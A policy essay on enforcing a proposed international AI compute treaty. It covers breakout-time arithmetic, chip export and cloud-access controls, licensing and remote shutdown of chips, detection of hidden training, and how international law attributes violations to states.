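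Hardware growth would shorten the time even if a pause stopped all capability research. In Gan's example, both countries stop their research and the gap between their models stays the same, but installed compute keeps doubling every six months. A follower that breaks the agreement later therefore has more compute, and its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. If the parties had agreed at the start that violations must be found within a year, inspectors could take ten months to find one that began a year into the pause and meet that standard, but the follower would already have caught up. Gan's numbers come from a scenario and are not forecasts, but catch-up time would still fall as long as compute keeps growing.

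### Copies of the finished model

A late response to a nuclear violation can still undo much of it. Inspectors can seal centrifuges, and a government can ship its enriched uranium abroad, as Iran did in 2015. The Soviet Union was able to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar years after its discovery. Each additional bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can weigh both.

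A training run produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. A file of a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it is easy, and every copy works as well as the original. After South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, the IAEA could compare the remaining uranium with records of what the country had produced. No similar check could show that a government had deleted every copy of a model.

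A violator could resume a training run that had been interrupted, because developers regularly save the partly trained model in case of a fault. If other states halted a 29-day run on 100,000 chips after 20 days, the violator could take the saved model elsewhere and complete the remaining nine days' work on 10,000 chips in about 90 days.

Scher and colleagues accept that their framework is mainly about preventing training. They write that once somebody has trained a model that can cause catastrophic harm just by running, governments would have to control the running of models as well, which would require more invasive measures. The same applies to a model that can do much of the work of AI research, because it could find more efficient algorithms that reduce the number of chips the violator needs for its next training run.

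The weights are useless without chips to run them, however, so a late response can still limit how many copies run at once. To generate a token, a short piece of text, a model performs roughly two operations for each parameter it uses. If it uses 500 billion, then 10,000 H100s working at a tenth of their peak speed could produce about a million tokens a second, enough for 20,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. Sixteen H100s could run about 30 copies, if the model fitted in their memory. A government that wanted to use the model throughout its economy or armed forces would need the large cluster, and probably many months to put it to work, during which other states could act.

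How much this helps depends on the danger. An economic or military advantage that builds up over years gives other states time to take chips away, but thirty copies might be enough to help design a biological weapon or find flaws in critical software. The violator can also run the model on the chips that trained it until somebody intervenes. After that, it could try to rent or steal some of the large capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

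### Buying time with limits on capacity

If a late response is much weaker, the parties need to slow breakout or respond faster. Better detection can only remove the delay before they learn of a violation. If inspectors need 20 days to find a hidden run, perfect detection saves those 20 days, but it saves no time against an open violator because the parties already know about the violation. Halving the violator's chips doubles its breakout time whether or not it hides.

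The breakout formula also gives the largest number of chips that leaves governments enough time to respond:

maximum chips = FLOP to prevent ÷ (response time × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

If governments need 90 days to stop a training run and want to prevent any run from reaching 10²⁶ FLOP, no potential violator can have more than about 32,000 H100-equivalents. For a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap would be about 320. The cap would also need to fall as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year, keeping the same capability 90 days away would require lowering the cap from 32,000 chips to about 5,400 after one year.

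A limit on idle chips would be easier to accept, and it might slow a company that does not want to interrupt its paying customers. But a government determined to finish its training run could take chips from those customers, so a limit meant to slow it has to cover all installed chips.

Limits on how companies use their chips have the same weakness. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies shift computing power from capabilities research to uses such as serving customers and safety research, with independent auditors checking the figures. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Under the cap, a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need more than six months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP of training, but it would need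 only 29 days if it abandoned the cap and used every chip. The proposal may well slow companies that comply, but it gives other states no extra time to stop a company that openly breaks the cap.

Governments could instead respond faster, for example by using chips that they can switch off remotely. This could cut the time before a response takes effect from weeks to hours, but the technology is not ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that on-chip controls would need 18 months to 4 years of development and another 4 years to become widespread enough.

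The most drastic option is to remove the chips. Scher and colleagues recognise that existing chips may make breakout too quick for others to intervene. They write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments decommissioned the chips and the industry that makes them. They chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using today's models, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough. Against an open violator, their plan would depend on governments being willing to act within days or weeks.

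## Removing the means: chips, cloud access and remote shutdown

Governments can also try to prevent violations without relying on the violator's fear of punishment. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished punishment, which threatens an attacker with harm, from denial, which reduces its chance of getting what it wants. He treated denial as a form of deterrence, because an attacker that sees strong defences may decide not to attack. Denying AI chips can stop even an actor that isn't deterred, because it can't train a large model without them.

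Economists of crime call a related effect incapacitation. A prison sentence may deter other burglars, but it also keeps the convicted burglar out of people's houses, whether or not he minds prison. Shavell modelled this effect separately from deterrence in 1987 and concluded that society should hold an offender for as long as the harm he would do if released exceeds the cost of holding him. For AI, incapacitation means taking or disabling chips that a violator already has.

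Supply controls still rely on deterrence, but they apply it to sellers instead of to a buyer who doesn't care about penalties. Chipmakers and cloud companies must refuse customers they would often like to serve, and they will do so mainly because they could otherwise lose factories, licences and other customers.

Governments can intervene at six points between the chip factory and the running chip. Ansari rated 20 hardware controls as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". The table lists the six points with the ratings of the most similar controls.

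| Control | Who operates it | Ansari's rating | Effect on a violator that already has chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment and memory | Supplier companies and their governments | Currently deployable | None for years |
| Chip sales | Chip designers and exporting governments | Currently deployable | Prevents growth and replacement |
| Cloud access | Data-centre operators and their governments | Currently deployable | Removes rented chips only |
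| Custody in monitored facilities | Inspectors, with the host government's consent | Not rated | Ends if the host expels the inspectors |
| Time-limited licences | Whoever signs the renewals | Requires R&D | Stops the chips when the licence expires |
| Remote disablement | Whoever can send the command | Requires R&D; politically speculative | Stops the chips if the command gets through |

### Chip-making equipment and memory

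Controls on equipment take the longest to work. A country that can't buy ASML's lithography machines or high-bandwidth memory will struggle to make competitive AI chips, but it keeps the chips it already has. If its government announced a 29-day training run, the run would finish long before the controls had any effect.

The draft treaty is stricter about equipment than about chips. Its members may normally sell AI chips to one another, as long as the treaty's technical body tracks the sale. They need consensus on the Executive Council to sell chip-making equipment, even to another member. Scher and colleagues explain that an AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them. They also warn that a country might join the treaty, build up an industry and then leave. Sales of chips or equipment to non-members face a presumption of denial. The Council may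 also cap annual chip production, and any plant that inspectors can't monitor must stop making AI chips.

The US Congress is considering a narrower version of this. The Match Act would make American allies stop selling chip-making equipment to China, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that the current text is a little softer. American officials would negotiate with the allies before imposing controls on foreign companies. Legislators also replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines already in China with a requirement that suppliers get US permission. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, so a service ban could reduce output much sooner than a sales ban.

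These controls also give the target a reason to build its own industry. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls speed up the rival's innovation, while lax ones let it keep evading them. Chinese chipmakers' profits rose by 2,850% in the first half of the year, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage*, which also mentions reports that a state-backed company will mass-produce lithography machines. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) notes that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips.

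It is hard to tell how much of this growth the controls caused. China was subsidising its chip industry well before the first US restrictions on AI chips in 2022, and scarcity alone can make chip profits rise sharply. In a 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former US official Chris McGuire rated Huawei's best chip slightly below an H100 on paper and probably further behind in practice. He thought Huawei was stuck with an older manufacturing process, but he also pointed out that total computing power is the measure that matters, and a country can get it by using more of the weaker chips.

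Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says Chinese industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If they can, a coalition that relies on foreign suppliers to enforce limits will lose much of its leverage over China and any country China supplies.

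### Chip sales and location checks

A ban on chip sales doesn't reduce what a violator can already do, but it stops the violator from doing more by buying more chips. In the earlier example, a year of algorithmic progress cut a violator's breakout time from 290 days to 48, or to 19 if the violator also kept buying chips at the pace of the market. A sales ban that worked perfectly would keep the breakout time at 48 days, which is 29 days longer than it would be without the ban.

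The United States has restricted advanced chip sales to China since 2022. Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling even the H200 there, which it could ship under licence. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, would block sales of the more advanced Blackwell generation to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months.

Some chips get through regardless. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation which found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had secretly reached China in three months. At the draft treaty's price of about $31,000 each, that would buy some 32,000 H100s, the same number as the cap calculated earlier for governments that need 90 days to stop a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Smugglers charge more than the list price and sell to many buyers, so no single actor is likely to have received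 that many. But Erich Grunewald, a researcher interviewed for the article, says that single shipments can reach 10,000 chips. That many could exceed the draft treaty's ceiling in three days.

Other estimates are less reliable than they look. The non-profit C4ADS linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to one Singapore company, Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The purchases don't prove smuggling, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. C4ADS identified only $13.4 million worth of restricted chips moving along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. However, American prosecutors have charged people with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of such chips.

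Location checks could make diversion harder to hide. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's signal can't have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years.

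No American law required such checks as of 4 December 2026, but one may soon. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It would also make chipmakers report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, along with the Match and AI Overwatch acts. Congress still has to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

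Nvidia now requires foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to install its Fleet Intelligence software so that it can verify where the chips are during US government inspections. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about one in 200 of the world's frontier AI chips. Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for refusing.

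An open violator would have little reason to worry about location checks, because they leave the chips running. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia deliberately left out any ability to disable chips, to head off concerns about back doors. Location checks can still help a government find the dealer who diverted a shipment and stop the next one.

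### Cloud access

Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could still rent them. After the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought large numbers of AI chips, and some sold the computing power to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that these sales appeared legal because the rules didn't expressly cover computing delivered as a service.

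Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a US licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure used in US export controls. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to about 758 H100s by the draft treaty's conversion. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), linked data centres count together, and the rule also covers chips installed abroad before it existed if their operator later starts to provide such access.

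At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would take 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, about 13 months to reach 10²⁵ and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The rule could therefore obstruct frontier training, but a customer that stayed just below the limit could still exceed the draft treaty's ceiling.

A cloud company can close an account within minutes, and Ansari notes that providers already do this routinely. But the law gives operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). In that time, 100,000 H100s could complete three runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

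The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its export regulations, and that it had supported a bill to extend its authority. A court might infer from this that the department lacked the authority to issue the rule. The AI Overwatch Act contains provisions on remote access that could settle the matter.

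Early reports suggest that the rule will hurt companies that depend on rented chips. Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, and that chips available in China couldn't fill the gap. The person thought Moonshot's next flagship might slip to around the middle of 2027 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times).

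This is an anonymous source's account of an internal forecast, and it assumes a complete cut-off. But Moonshot is already looking for capacity in Europe, and the US government may grant some operators licences. The delay to the next model from Z.ai, another Chinese developer, is even weaker evidence, because it was partly due to American companies getting better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. Triolo expects the effect of a cut-off to vary between developers, since Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do.

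Moonshot's forecast still illustrates how denial works. If the delay happens, it will be because data-centre operators in other countries fear losing access to Nvidia's chips, whether or not Moonshot itself fears American penalties. The control has no such effect on a government that owns its chips, and a government could also seize foreign-owned data centres on its territory.

Customers can also try to split their work among several providers, none of which sees all of it. Ansari notes that this is hard to detect unless the providers share information. Before the new rule applied, Moonshot reportedly combined capacity from multiple cloud companies for its Kimi K3 model.

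The draft treaty restricts renting chips to non-members less than selling chips to them. Non-members could still use chips inside member countries, where inspectors would check that nobody was training a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues mention a complete ban on renting to non-members as an optional addition. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed, only the draft treaty includes restrictions of this kind.

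### Custody in monitored facilities

Under the draft treaty, companies keep ownership of their chips but give up much of their control over them. Inspectors have continuous access to every declared facility. If they can't establish what the chips are doing, the operator must switch the chips off. Owners of small clusters may have to move them into larger data centres and use them remotely. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

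Inspectors can also restrict what a cluster can do. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. A data centre with slow connections between its chips can therefore serve customers but can't easily train a large model. A government that threw out the inspectors would first have to install faster connections, which would lengthen its breakout time somewhat.

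Koopmanschap and Barten consider custody technically sufficient, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. However, they leave out sovereignty. A government that expels the inspectors controls the power switch. Custody would still help other countries, because the expulsion is an unmistakable warning and the register lists where the chips are. Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated partly so that other states could disable them more easily, if necessary by force.

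Custody of the chips could continue after an expulsion if they were held in another country. Scher and colleagues suggest, again as an option, that countries could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it if its owner left the agreement. Suppose a country's companies own 100,000 H100s and keep 90,000 of them abroad. If the government openly breaks the limit and the hosts cut off access, it has 10,000 chips left, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 290 days instead of 29. The host would have to be willing to offend the owner, and few governments would want their military or intelligence systems housed in another country.

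The draft treaty's withdrawal clause has a similar aim. A state must give 12 months' notice, and during that time it must hand its large clusters and chip-making equipment to facilities the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. The clause would prevent a state from leaving legally and then training a forbidden model only if the state complied, and a state leaving for that purpose has a strong reason to keep its chips. Scher and colleagues accept that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice and mention North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme under sanctions.

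### Time-limited operating licences

A licensed chip needs regular permission to keep working. An authority signs a digital licence, the chip checks the signature, and when the licence runs out the chip slows down or stops. This happens without a command from outside, so the owner can't prevent it by expelling inspectors or disconnecting the building from the internet.

Ansari describes two versions. In the first, an expired licence reduces a chip to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already does something commercially similar by selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock. The second version, designed by James Petrie, puts thousands of small security blocks on each chip. Each block controls an essential piece of circuitry and holds an allowance of computation that shrinks with use. Ten thousand such blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

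The length of the licence determines how much computing a violator can do before the chips stop. Suppose a government with 100,000 licensed H100s expels the inspectors just after a renewal. It could complete a 29-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP on a 30-day licence, but only about a quarter of that run on a seven-day licence. If the chips then slowed to 1% of their normal speed, the rest would take another six years. To keep the same cluster below the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, licences would have to expire within seven hours.

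Very short licences would also inconvenience law-abiding users, because a fault at the licensing authority could stop hospitals' and banks' AI systems within hours. An allowance counted in operations has the same drawback, because serving customers uses it up just as training does. Governments could give longer licences to chips that other measures, such as slow connections, already prevent from being used for training.

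Licences can also stop violations that nobody has detected. If the chips hidden at the smelter had needed licence renewals, and the authority had granted them only to chips in declared facilities, the hidden chips would have stopped working while the hall was still secret.

The obvious weakness is that the owner physically possesses the chip. Ansari sorts potential attackers into three tiers. Commercial companies would mostly look for flaws in software, and good engineering can make that more expensive than complying. Well-funded groups in permissive countries could also attack selected chips physically, and Ansari doubts that blocks as small as Petrie's leave enough room for strong protection. States have specialised laboratories that can defeat the safeguards on an individual chip, but doing this to thousands would be economically implausible. Ansari thinks the more serious danger from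 states is sabotage during design or manufacture, which could affect an entire production run.

Ansari concludes that safeguards needn't be perfect against states as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is roughly how the International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals. That standard is reasonable for a government that fears exposure, but it does nothing about an open violator, for whom all that matters is how many chips it can unlock and how quickly. If a state laboratory unlocked 100 H100s a week, it would have 5,200 after a year. Those chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under six days but would need a year and a half to reach 10²⁶. Licences are therefore much better at enforcing a high compute limit than a low one.

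Nearly all of this has yet to be built. Current chips have some of the parts, including secret keys fixed at manufacture and checks on the software that starts the chip. Nvidia added them to protect cloud customers from one another, and they don't protect a chip from physical attack by its owner. Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if governments already know where the chips are.

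### Remote disablement

A remote off-switch would be the fastest control. The draft treaty's possible verification methods include having the Executive Council deactivate chips when inspectors can't confirm their compliance. A signal could reach a data centre in less than a second, so nearly all the delay would come from deciding to send it. But a government that controls the building may be able to block the signal, so a serious design would probably combine an off-switch with expiring licences.

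Political resistance may be harder to overcome than the engineering problems. Chip production depends on a few countries, and an importer would have to trust them never to use remote shutdown in a trade dispute or a war. Ansari rates the politics of remote disablement as speculative for this reason, and notes that even the International Atomic Energy Agency can't shut down a member's reactor remotely. A state that objects to remote shutdown has another reason to buy or develop chips without it.

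A government might abuse the same power at home. Ansari cites warnings that officials could use chip registries and licences to suppress opponents or independent research, and that large AI companies could influence the rules to keep out competitors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger and propose narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency. They also argue that unrestricted development of superintelligence would concentrate power far more, but only people who share their forecast will find this persuasive.

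Several governments could share control, but who has the advantage would then depend on the voting rule. Any one government could shut down everybody's chips if renewals required unanimous approval, or protect a violator if shutdowns did. The draft treaty's Council has the second problem, since the United States and China must agree. Scher and colleagues also suggest mutual kill switches, which would let either country permanently disable the other's clusters. That would remove the veto, but a false alarm or a stolen key could destroy a large part of a country's computing power.

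Designers have proposed a majority vote, which would avoid both extremes, but nobody has worked out such a scheme in detail. Ansari rates shared cryptographic control of training runs as speculative and lists what is missing, including rules for choosing the governments and for handling one that doesn't respond.

### Where the controls break down

Koopmanschap and Barten divide chip control into three problems: preventing the misuse of monitored chips, ensuring that new chips are monitored, and finding unmonitored chips. They seek an "enforcement breaking point" for each, the compute threshold at which a policy stops being effective.

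They expect the first two to remain manageable as thresholds fall. Inspectors monitor each chip individually, so cluster size matters less, and a handful of factories make all new chips. Secret chip factories could become feasible if much simpler chips were enough for a violation, but the factories would still be easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch has matched only about 15% of all the chips to specific facilities, though it looked only for large facilities. Hidden chips quickly get harder to find as data centres get smaller. Satellite detection is reliable above 10 megawatts (10,000 H100-equivalents),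 but only an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are that large, while 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 100 kilowatts.

Whether small hidden clusters matter depends on the compute ceiling. With a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors could ignore a hidden site with 1,000 H100s for now, because it would take eight years to reach the ceiling. With a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have 29 days to find it. A treaty body that lowers its ceiling to keep up with better algorithms will have to find smaller and smaller clusters.

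A violator could also train a model across many small, linked sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. The delayed Z.ai model has roughly 3 trillion, and it is unclear whether dispersed training can keep up with the frontier. The draft treaty bans research into dispersed training methods, partly in case it can. If it does, satellites will detect less and cutting the power at one site will achieve little. Licences would still work, because each chip needs its own renewal wherever it is.

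However, chips without licences will remain in use for years. Their share of the world's computing power will shrink as new production grows, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. A group with 10,000 old H100s in 2030 will have the same computing power as it has now, and much better algorithms.

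## What makes evidence of a violation attributable

Some violations will get past controls on chips, and other governments will then have to decide whom to act against. This can be difficult even when nobody hides the computing, because a government might let a company train a forbidden model and then deny involvement.

An accusation against a state rests on four claims: that a prohibited training run took place, that it took place at a particular facility, that a particular operator carried it out, and that the state is responsible for what the operator did. A complete record of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 chips would settle the first claim but provide almost no evidence of the state's responsibility.

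### Records for each claim

| Claim | Most useful records | What they may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A prohibited run took place | Chip logs, network data, power readings | Whether all the computing belonged to one run |
| It took place at this facility | Chip identities, location checks, site inspections | Where the chips were on earlier dates |
| This operator carried it out | Cloud accounts, contracts, payments, staff testimony | Who stood behind the account |
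| This state is responsible | Orders, funding records, permits, official statements | Whether officials directed the run or merely knew of it |

Running at half their peak speed, the 10,000 H100s at the smelter would pass the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 56 hours, so inspectors would not have to reconstruct the whole three-week run. Power readings could show that the chips were busy for that long, but not what they were doing. A network tap, which copies the data passing between chips, would reveal more, since chips exchange far more data when they train a model together. The chips' own logs could be the most informative.

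A chip can sign its log with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. The signature identifies the chip, and the treaty's register lists where that chip should be. To show where it actually was, inspectors need a location check from the time of the run or a visit to the site. Cloud accounts and invoices can then link the chips to a customer. If the customer is a shell company, an engineer who worked on the run may be the only person able to say who gave the orders.

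*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of evidence: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The technical layers mostly record what machines did, while people and intelligence agencies can also reveal who was in charge. Baker and colleagues think the methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, but the technical ones need much more development. Early cases might therefore depend heavily on testimony.

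Records are more convincing if nobody could have changed them afterwards. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes network taps that compute a short digital fingerprint of the data they observe. The data centre keeps the data and gives inspectors only the signed fingerprints. Inspectors can later pick a sample of the data to check in a secure room, and any alteration would produce a different fingerprint. The records could show which hardware performed each computation and when.

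A fingerprint mismatch could result from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Under the working draft, the parties would agree on an investigation procedure that always ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. Allowing a third finding, "unresolved", would be safer, because investigators who must choose between the two will sometimes have to guess.

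### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare enough. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier that uses nine readings from a chip, including its temperature, power draw and memory use, to detect whether the chip is training a model. On ordinary workloads, it flagged 98.9% of those that were training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of those that were not.

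Suppose inspectors run 10,000 checks at data centres that are not supposed to train models, and 1% of the checks coincide with training. The classifier would flag 99 of the 100 checks that coincide with training and 303 of the other 9,900. Only 99 of the 402 flags, about a quarter, would be correct. If one check in a thousand coincided with training, about 3% of the flags would be correct.

Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.39% of their classifier's flags were correct, but their error rates imply that about half of their test cases were training workloads. An inspector who quoted the 97% figure to a treaty council after a routine sweep, where training would be much rarer, would greatly overstate the evidence.

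Even a correct flag might not indicate a violation, because the draft treaty lets anyone train below 10²² FLOP. Investigators would still need to know how large the run was.

Corroboration can make the flags much more reliable. Suppose a second source has the same error rates as the classifier but errs independently. If inspectors pursue only cases that both sources flag, they keep 98 of the 99 correct flags and about 9 of the 303 false ones. About 91% of the remaining flags are then correct, but inspectors miss two violations in a hundred instead of one.

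Combining two sources of evidence helps only if they have different reasons to be wrong. An unusual scientific computation that draws power in the same pattern as training might fool both a classifier that reads the chip's power draw and a power meter on the building. If the two always made the same mistakes, the meter would add nothing. Running the classifier again on the same job a minute later adds little for the same reason. A purchase contract or an engineer's testimony can also be wrong, but not because of the chip's power draw.

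A flag is also stronger evidence when inspectors already have reason to suspect the site. If a credible whistleblower's report had put the probability of training at a particular data centre at 50%, a flag there would raise it to 97%. Inspectors could therefore use the classifier to follow up tips or to decide where to look for other evidence, but a flag from a routine sweep would be a poor basis for sanctions.

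### When a state answers for a company

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the main rules on the fourth claim in its *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as statements of customary law, which binds all states. A state is responsible for conduct that the law attributes to it and that breaches one of its international obligations.

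Four of the articles matter most for AI companies:

- Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, armies, courts and provincial governments.
- Article 5 covers bodies that the law has given governmental powers, when they use those powers. A railway company with its own police acts for the state when its officers make an arrest, but not when it sells tickets.
- Article 8 covers people who act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" a state.
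- Article 11 covers private conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own. In 1980 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied this idea to the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran, which became an act of the Iranian state once Iran's leaders had approved it and decided to prolong it.

The Article 8 test is hard to meet. The leading example is Bosnia's case against Serbia over the 1995 Srebrenica massacre, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007*, Belgrade had given those forces money and equipment and had paid some of their officers, but the Court did not attribute the massacre to Serbia. To meet the test, Bosnia had to prove more than general support. It had to show that Belgrade gave instructions for the operation or had "effective control" over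 it. Alternatively, Bosnia could have shown that the forces were completely dependent on Serbia and merely its instrument, but the Court found that they had real autonomy.

Now suppose the company at the smelter is telling the truth when it says that it is a cloud provider and that a foreign customer used its chips for the forbidden run. If the customer is a military laboratory, its home state is responsible under Article 4. If it is a private company, investigators need evidence that officials ordered or controlled this particular run, for example by setting its size and starting date. Grants, cheap loans and state ownership would not be enough, although state ownership might help investigators decide where to look for orders.

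The provider's decision to rent out its chips is not an act of the host state. But if the host had authorised the provider by law to approve training runs on the government's behalf, an approval would be an act of the host under Article 5. A government that hands its checks over to cloud companies may therefore become responsible for their decisions. If the host's president merely praised the finished model, that would probably not count as adopting the run under Article 11.

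The host can also be responsible for its own failure to act. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 people died. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the ICJ held Albania responsible because Albania had known of the mines and warned nobody, though the court never established who had laid them. The court relied partly on every state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

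Such duties require a standard of effort that lawyers call "due diligence". A United Nations compilation of cases on the 2001 articles includes a ruling that whether a state met this standard is a separate question from attribution. Investigators have to show what the government knew, could have done and did, but not that the smelter company acted for the government. The ICJ took the same approach to Srebrenica. It found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide because Serbia had unusual influence over the Bosnian Serb forces, must have known of the serious risk, and had not shown that it took any step to prevent the massacre.

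But such a finding may bring a weaker remedy. The ICJ ordered no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide because it could not establish that Serbian efforts would have succeeded. A host that ignored warnings about the smelter might similarly argue that the customer would have trained the model elsewhere.

A compute treaty could make the fourth claim easier to prove. The draft treaty forbids members from permitting prohibited runs in their jurisdiction. A stricter version could make each state guarantee that no such run takes place on its territory, so that the run itself would prove the breach. A state can generally be responsible for a breach it did not intend, and it cannot use gaps in its own laws as an excuse. But the stricter rule would also put an honest government in breach if its inspectors missed one container of chips, and countries with weak regulators might refuse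 to sign.

### How much proof is enough

The ICJ's rules do not set a standard of proof. *Annexe 4 (2015)*, a legal analysis on the website of the Russian former oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky, counts at least five standards that the Court has applied and notes that the parties do not learn which one applies until the judgment. That is a good reason for a compute treaty to specify its own standard.

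The evidence in Corfu Channel was strong enough to support one accusation but not another. Britain argued that two Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, said he had seen crews loading mines onto the ships shortly before the explosions. The Court found this inconclusive for "a charge of such exceptional gravity against a State".

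The Court accepted indirect evidence that Albania had known about the mines. Because a state controls its own territory, the victim often cannot obtain direct proof, so the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference. The inferences still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt". Albania had been watching the channel closely, and the minelayers would have had to spend at least two hours near its coast. To test what a lookout could notice, court-appointed experts sent a blacked-out ship past a coastal monastery on a moonless night, and observers there saw and heard it.

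Eleven judges found Albania responsible and five disagreed. The Soviet judge, Krylov, doubted in *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov* that indirect evidence could ever establish one state's responsibility to another. Another judge objected that nobody knew the date of the minelaying or the weather that night.

Similar reasoning could apply to the smelter. The hall's location alone would not prove that the government knew about it, because the Court said control of territory does not by itself shift the burden of proof. The case would be much stronger if a state-owned grid company had approved the connection, an inspector had visited the hall and officials had then ignored a written warning.

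For Srebrenica, the ICJ required "fully conclusive" evidence that genocide had occurred and that Serbia was responsible. For the charges that Serbia failed to prevent and punish genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the accusation. IWPR's *Genocide Acquittal Provokes Legal Debate* reports complaints that the standard was too high. Conducting a forbidden training run is a less serious accusation than genocide, so a court might require less certainty. But it might not if the draft treaty's presumption made it treat the run as an attempt to build superintelligence.

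Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person is guilty. A conviction can help a case against a state, and the ICJ treated findings of fact by the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal as highly persuasive. But the ICJ also held that it could find a state responsible for genocide without any individual conviction. Convicting the smelter company's director would be strong evidence for the first three claims but might not prove the government's role.

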